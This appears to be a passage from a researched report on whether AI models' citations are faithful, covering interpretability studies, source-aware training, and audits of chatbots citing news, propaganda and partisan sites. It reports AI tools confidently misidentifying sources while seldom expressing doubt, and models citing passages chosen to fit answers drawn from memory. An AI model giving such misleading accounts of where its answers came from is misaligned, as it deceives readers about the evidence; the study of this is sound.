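Abbas and colleagues also tried four standard checkers, models that judge whether a passage supports a claim. None was much better than chance at identifying answers from memory. The researchers argue that no such checker could work, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. In ordinary use, even a perfect checker would fail when the passage and the model's memory agree. But that doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value. The checkers must have overlooked changed dates, which a better one might catch.

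### What happens inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of an 8-billion-weight Llama model that determine whether it adds a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. In one run the prompt also included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an unrelated fact of the same form. They copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other, then measured how this changed the odds of the model opening a citation bracket rather than ending the sentence.

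The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing, in this case Uganda. The model's early layers seem to mark the name in the question as one that also appears in the document. Changing the internal state at that one word could restore the citation or prevent it, although the question's text was the same in both runs. If the model cited documents because it had taken the answer from them, its internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", should have been among those that affected the decision most, but it was not.

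Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may happen in parallel with answering and rely on shortcuts such as matching names. This would help explain why a few words could move a citation to a cartoon that was already about the Joker. They restored over 90% of missing citations in these simple cases by strengthening the parts they had identified. With several documents, the same change raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the method is far from a practical fix. They studied a single model and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they have not shown that citing and answering are separate processes.

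Models keep some record of where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues asked four models a question and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document in the model's stored working state between the two questions never changed the reply to the second, so the models weren't rereading the document to decide. When the researchers instead copied in the stored state for the same question and answer from a run with a different document, the reply always followed the copied state. But this record may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also started from runs in which the reply was what they expected, so the experiment doesn't show how often such replies are accurate.

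A probe can read a similar record directly. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether an answer came from memory or from a passage. The probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1, but in their training examples only one of the two could have supplied the answer, and post-rationalisation is a problem mainly when both could. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing the probabilities a model gives to its answer with and without the passages, but this mostly revealed what the model already knew. At best, 45% of the answers they flagged came from memory. They did not try probes of the model's internal state, which might do better.

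### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

To show what an answer from memory relied on, a citation would have to name the training document where the model learned the fact. Ordinary training gives the model no way to do this, and Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to add one in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*.

The researchers generated 100,000 short documents about imaginary people, with facts such as where each person studied or worked. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document had an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their identifiers, and tested it on questions about the other half.

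They compared four ways of using the identifier with ordinary training:

- at the start of each document
- at the end of each document
- after every sentence
- at the end, with the model also learning to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier

Only the last two let the model cite documents from the second half. Putting the identifier at the start of a document worked badly and made answers worse, so the web addresses that other researchers have put in front of training documents would probably not teach a model to cite. When the identifier came at the end, the model learned to connect it to the whole document rather than to each fact.

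When trained on text with a document identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% after ordinary training. When its answer was correct, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time, or 39.8% if the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. Repeating the identifier added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Having the model recite the document hurt this ability less, but it makes every answer longer.

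The method also needed data augmentation, which here meant training on three versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Without it, the model could not connect identifiers to individual facts. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this on real text, using titles as identifiers. The table shows the percentage of citations that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights got right.

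| Training before fine-tuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Generated questions and answers about the documents | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Khalifa and colleagues' best placement hardly worked on real documents. The model did better on Wikipedia even without training, probably because it could guess titles, since an article about a person is usually titled with that person's name. The method in the last row had a language model write practice questions. Some questions gave a title and asked for facts from that document, while others required an answer that combined several documents and cited each one.

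This was a large improvement, but at least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. It also required about seven times as much generated text as original text. At that ratio, the Olmo 3 corpus would require about 42 trillion tokens of generated text. In a separate test, results were still improving at a ratio of 16 to 1.

In the corpus of imaginary people, the right document to cite had to be the one the model learned the fact from. But on the web, hundreds of pages may state the same fact, so a page that supports it may not be the one the model learned it from. Huang and colleagues therefore measured whether the cited page supported the fact (correctness), not whether the model had relied on that page (faithfulness).

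Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by giving identifiers only to reliable sources, such as Wikipedia. This could bring back post-rationalisation. If a model learned a claim from a forum but can only name Wikipedia articles, it might cite the article that best fits the claim.

A developer can instead search the corpus after the model has answered. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for corpora of trillions of tokens. It looks for word-for-word matches, so it can miss text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace worked poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables. A match also shows only that the text was in the corpus, not that the model relied on it.

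### What a faithful citation is worth

A correct but unfaithful citation, which supports the answer although the model did not rely on it, has some value because the reader can open the page and find evidence for the claim. That may be enough for readers who don't care how the model found its answer. But the evidence is weaker than it looks if the model chose the page because it supported the answer.

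Suppose any one page states a claim 50% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If we pick a page without knowing what it says and it states the claim, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 5. Now suppose a model already believes the claim and searches five independent pages for one that agrees. It will find one 97% of the time if the claim is true and 41% of the time if it is false. That page raises the odds by a factor of only about 2.4, and the reader has no way of knowing about the pages the model passed over.

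Unfaithful citations also hide bad sources. When AI Overviews recommended glue on pizza, citing the Reddit comment would have let readers see that the advice was a joke. If the model had cited a cookery site that mentioned cheese sliding off pizza, readers would have checked the wrong source. Historians have the same problem when an author copies a rumour but names a respectable witness, because they end up examining the witness's reliability instead of the rumour's.

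A faithful citation only shows the reader which document to examine, and that document may be wrong. Abbas and colleagues changed the first iPhone's release year from 2007 to 1967 in the passages they gave a Qwen model. The model answered that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967, and its citations for this false date were both correct and faithful.

One drastic way to make citations faithful is to leave the model with little memory to answer from. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they learn few facts. Without any documents, one with 1.7 billion weights answered 3.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary model. Such a model would have to rely on the pages it reads, but it would also have few learned facts to check them against. The Qwen model that objected to false dates could do so only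 because it had learned the true ones.

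## How do public AI assistants handle unreliable sources?

In audits from 2026, popular chatbots usually rejected false stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, but they hardly ever mentioned that a news site they cited belonged to a political group. These audits test whole products. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini combines a language model with a search system and its company's rules, and outsiders normally see only the final answer.

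### Finding the original article

In March 2025, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reported a test of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They then asked eight tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was easy with a search engine, since pasting any excerpt into Google returned the original among the first three results.

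The researchers checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they seldom declined.

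This was a test of external criticism, since the tools had to identify where a text came from but not judge whether it was true. Some of them linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original article. A reader who mistakes the copy and the original for separate reports will count one source twice. In Grok 3's answers to 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages, so readers couldn't check them.

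The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

### Answering questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

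Library Learning Space, a news site for librarians, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major factual errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a smaller BBC study from February 2025.

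The broadcasters are pressing regulators to enforce laws on digital services and media pluralism, so they have an interest in these findings. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would be useful, since a figure from October 2025 is already a poor guide to current products.

In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. The 90% includes answers that failed on any of the three, and only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

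The chatbots also cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's *Global Times* and Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). For ChatGPT the figure was 51%. Citing such an outlet can be useful, since the *Global Times* is good evidence of what the Chinese government wants people to believe. But it is a mistake to take its word on a disputed event, and Forum AI found that the chatbots routinely treated state media as reliable.

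### Rejecting foreign propaganda

The most encouraging results come from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one worded as if the story were true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed it.

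In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the internet. NPR collected ordinary results from four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex) and the AI summaries that the first three display. It then asked three things about each AI answer:

1. Did it begin with an accurate answer, or by challenging the false premise?
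2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer that passed all three counted as a debunk, and one that failed all three was a complete failure. NPR called anything in between "muddled".

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery, and Gemini attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

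NPR also describes an answer that was partly helpful but did not count as a debunk. Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and warned in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, but it didn't identify the source as a forgery. *Le Point* had never published the story. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine.

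NPR compared AI tools with search engines by counting only the worst failures. An AI tool failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

This standard was generous to the search engines, because an engine passed if it returned one good link, even if a user might have clicked on a false one. But one of the four engines was Yandex, which is Russian, and its results may have raised the search engines' average failure rate on Russian propaganda.

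Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half, so their results cover different sets of questions. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the sources cited in AI Overviews did not support about one in nine of their factual claims.

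Thirty questions about 15 stories is a small sample, but Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, had independently found a similar range of failure rates when testing some of the same chatbots with similar claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% in August 2024. The 2026 results look better, but they concern different claims and a different set of tools, so they don't prove that chatbots have improved.

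NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English, so their results may overstate how well the chatbots do in other languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think the Chinese government's control of the media has given it some influence over what models write in Chinese.

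### Who is behind the local news?

On September 25, 2026, NewsGuard published an audit in Politico with much worse results. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text.

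| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot's percentage is based on 24 answers, so Copilot and Claude differ by one answer. The prompts also involved particular partisan sites, so the overall rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions about elections. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more articles during the period, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models favoured the left.

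Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. Neither site's name indicates this. The *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet unrelated to *The Alaska Independent*, had reported in August who was behind both sites. The information was on the web, but a chatbot would have had to leave the page to find it, as the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study did.

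NewsGuard benefits commercially from this finding because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The NPR results are less useful to it as advertising, so they deserve slightly more credit. Readers can check some of the results themselves by asking a chatbot about an election and looking up who owns the sites it cites. Researchers can also request newer false stories and prompts from NewsGuard to run their own tests, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

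### Why chatbots can pass one audit and fail the other

A chatbot can reject a false story by corroboration, comparing it with other reports, even if it doesn't know who owns the sites it reads or has never heard of some of them. For each story in the NPR test, NewsGuard had already written a fact-check, and other outlets had often reported what happened. The question also drew attention to the disputed claim. A model that searched for the monastery could find reports that Russia had shelled it and compare them with the claim in the question.

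In the election audit, the prompts weren't about ownership, and the partisan articles may have contained no false statements. A site can mislead readers by choosing which true stories to cover, and comparing its claims with other reports won't reveal that. The chatbot would have had to investigate the site without being asked.

The two audits also differed in that NPR judged whether an answer was right about the story, whereas NewsGuard counted citations and disclosures. An answer that described a candidate's record accurately could do well on NPR's measure but badly on NewsGuard's if it relied on a site that an allied group pays for. Similarly, NPR found that the AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, but the chatbots were less likely to leave a falsehood unchallenged.

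Chatbots can sometimes identify who is behind a claim. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In another NewsGuard audit, Copilot answered a question about the same petition by citing AmigoNews.net, which claimed eight million signatures. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, had identified that site as one of 13 fake news sites operated by employees of Chinese state media.

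### Approved sources, outside ratings and the model's judgement

Developers describe in general terms how their assistants should treat sources. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The version quoted in August 2026 included an instruction to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". OpenAI reorganised the document in October and now relies more on the model's judgement in cases its instructions don't cover. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to point out when sources "may conflict or carry a particular viewpoint".

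The election audit is a fairly direct test of Anthropic's aim. Claude cited partisan sites in about 12 answers, half of its total, and identified a site as partisan in at most one of them. Neither company's statement explains how the model should recognise a reliable source or an owner's viewpoint, so in practice the developers leave most of this judgment to the model and the search system.

A company could instead let its assistant retrieve pages only from approved publishers. A list that left out *The Alaska Independent* would have stopped every chatbot from citing it, however poor the model's judgement. But a list can also exclude the best source. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. A chatbot found and summarised that page for him, which it couldn't have done if it were limited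 to large English-language publishers. Such a list might also have omitted the *Juneau Independent*, whose reporting revealed who was behind the Alaskan sites.

Some AI companies pay publishers for direct access to their articles. These licensing deals don't certify that a publisher is reliable, but they give an assistant text with a known origin. In the Tow Center's test, the deals did not ensure accurate citations. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no web address for it.

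Outside ratings warn the reader about unreliable sources without changing which sources the assistant uses. NewsGuard's extension displays its ratings alongside an answer the model has already written, so it can't improve the answer, and it helps only people who pay for it. A developer could give the ratings to the model before it writes, much as Pan and colleagues gave their models credibility labels. The model would then depend on the rater's judgement, including any mistakes or political bias.

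Lists and ratings also take time to catch up with new sites. *The Alaska Independent* registered its web address on May 30, 2026, about five months before the election. A model that investigates unfamiliar sites could in principle assess a new one on its first day, though the information it needs may not be on the web yet.

Caulfield has found that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to recheck the evidence and sources. This is one expert's experience, but it fits the controlled experiments in which models recognised a better source but didn't act on it. If he is right, developers could build this recheck into the product.

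### Search, model or company rules?

When an assistant repeats propaganda, an audit seldom shows which part of the product failed. The search system may have found only propaganda, or the model may have read a good fact-check and ignored it. Company rules also affect audit results. In the Tow Center's test, Gemini declined to identify some excerpts because they appeared to be about politics, although the publishers allowed its crawler to read their sites. These refusals reveal little about whether the model could have traced the excerpts.

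Companies can also fix a particular failure without making the model better at judging sources. After NPR shared the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google also updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore show an improvement, but the assistants might still fail similar questions about a new story.

State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have misled the model. Another possibility is that some stories had little reliable coverage, which led Claude both to cite more state media and to make more mistakes. Wack's research gives some support to the second explanation, since he found that AI tools are less accurate when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

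Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers to such questions. An assistant that rejects an old myth may therefore have learned the correction during training, in which case its answer would be weak evidence of how it weighs the pages it retrieves. Training is less likely to explain the NPR results, because the false stories had appeared only in the preceding months.

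An auditor would need a record of the pages the assistant retrieved to separate these causes. The auditor could give the same pages to several models to see how much the model matters, then give one model the pages found by different search systems to test the effect of search. Running the same model with and without the company's rules would isolate the effect of those rules. Outsiders can do some of this with models that companies let them use directly, but the companies hold most of the records of what their assistants read before answering.
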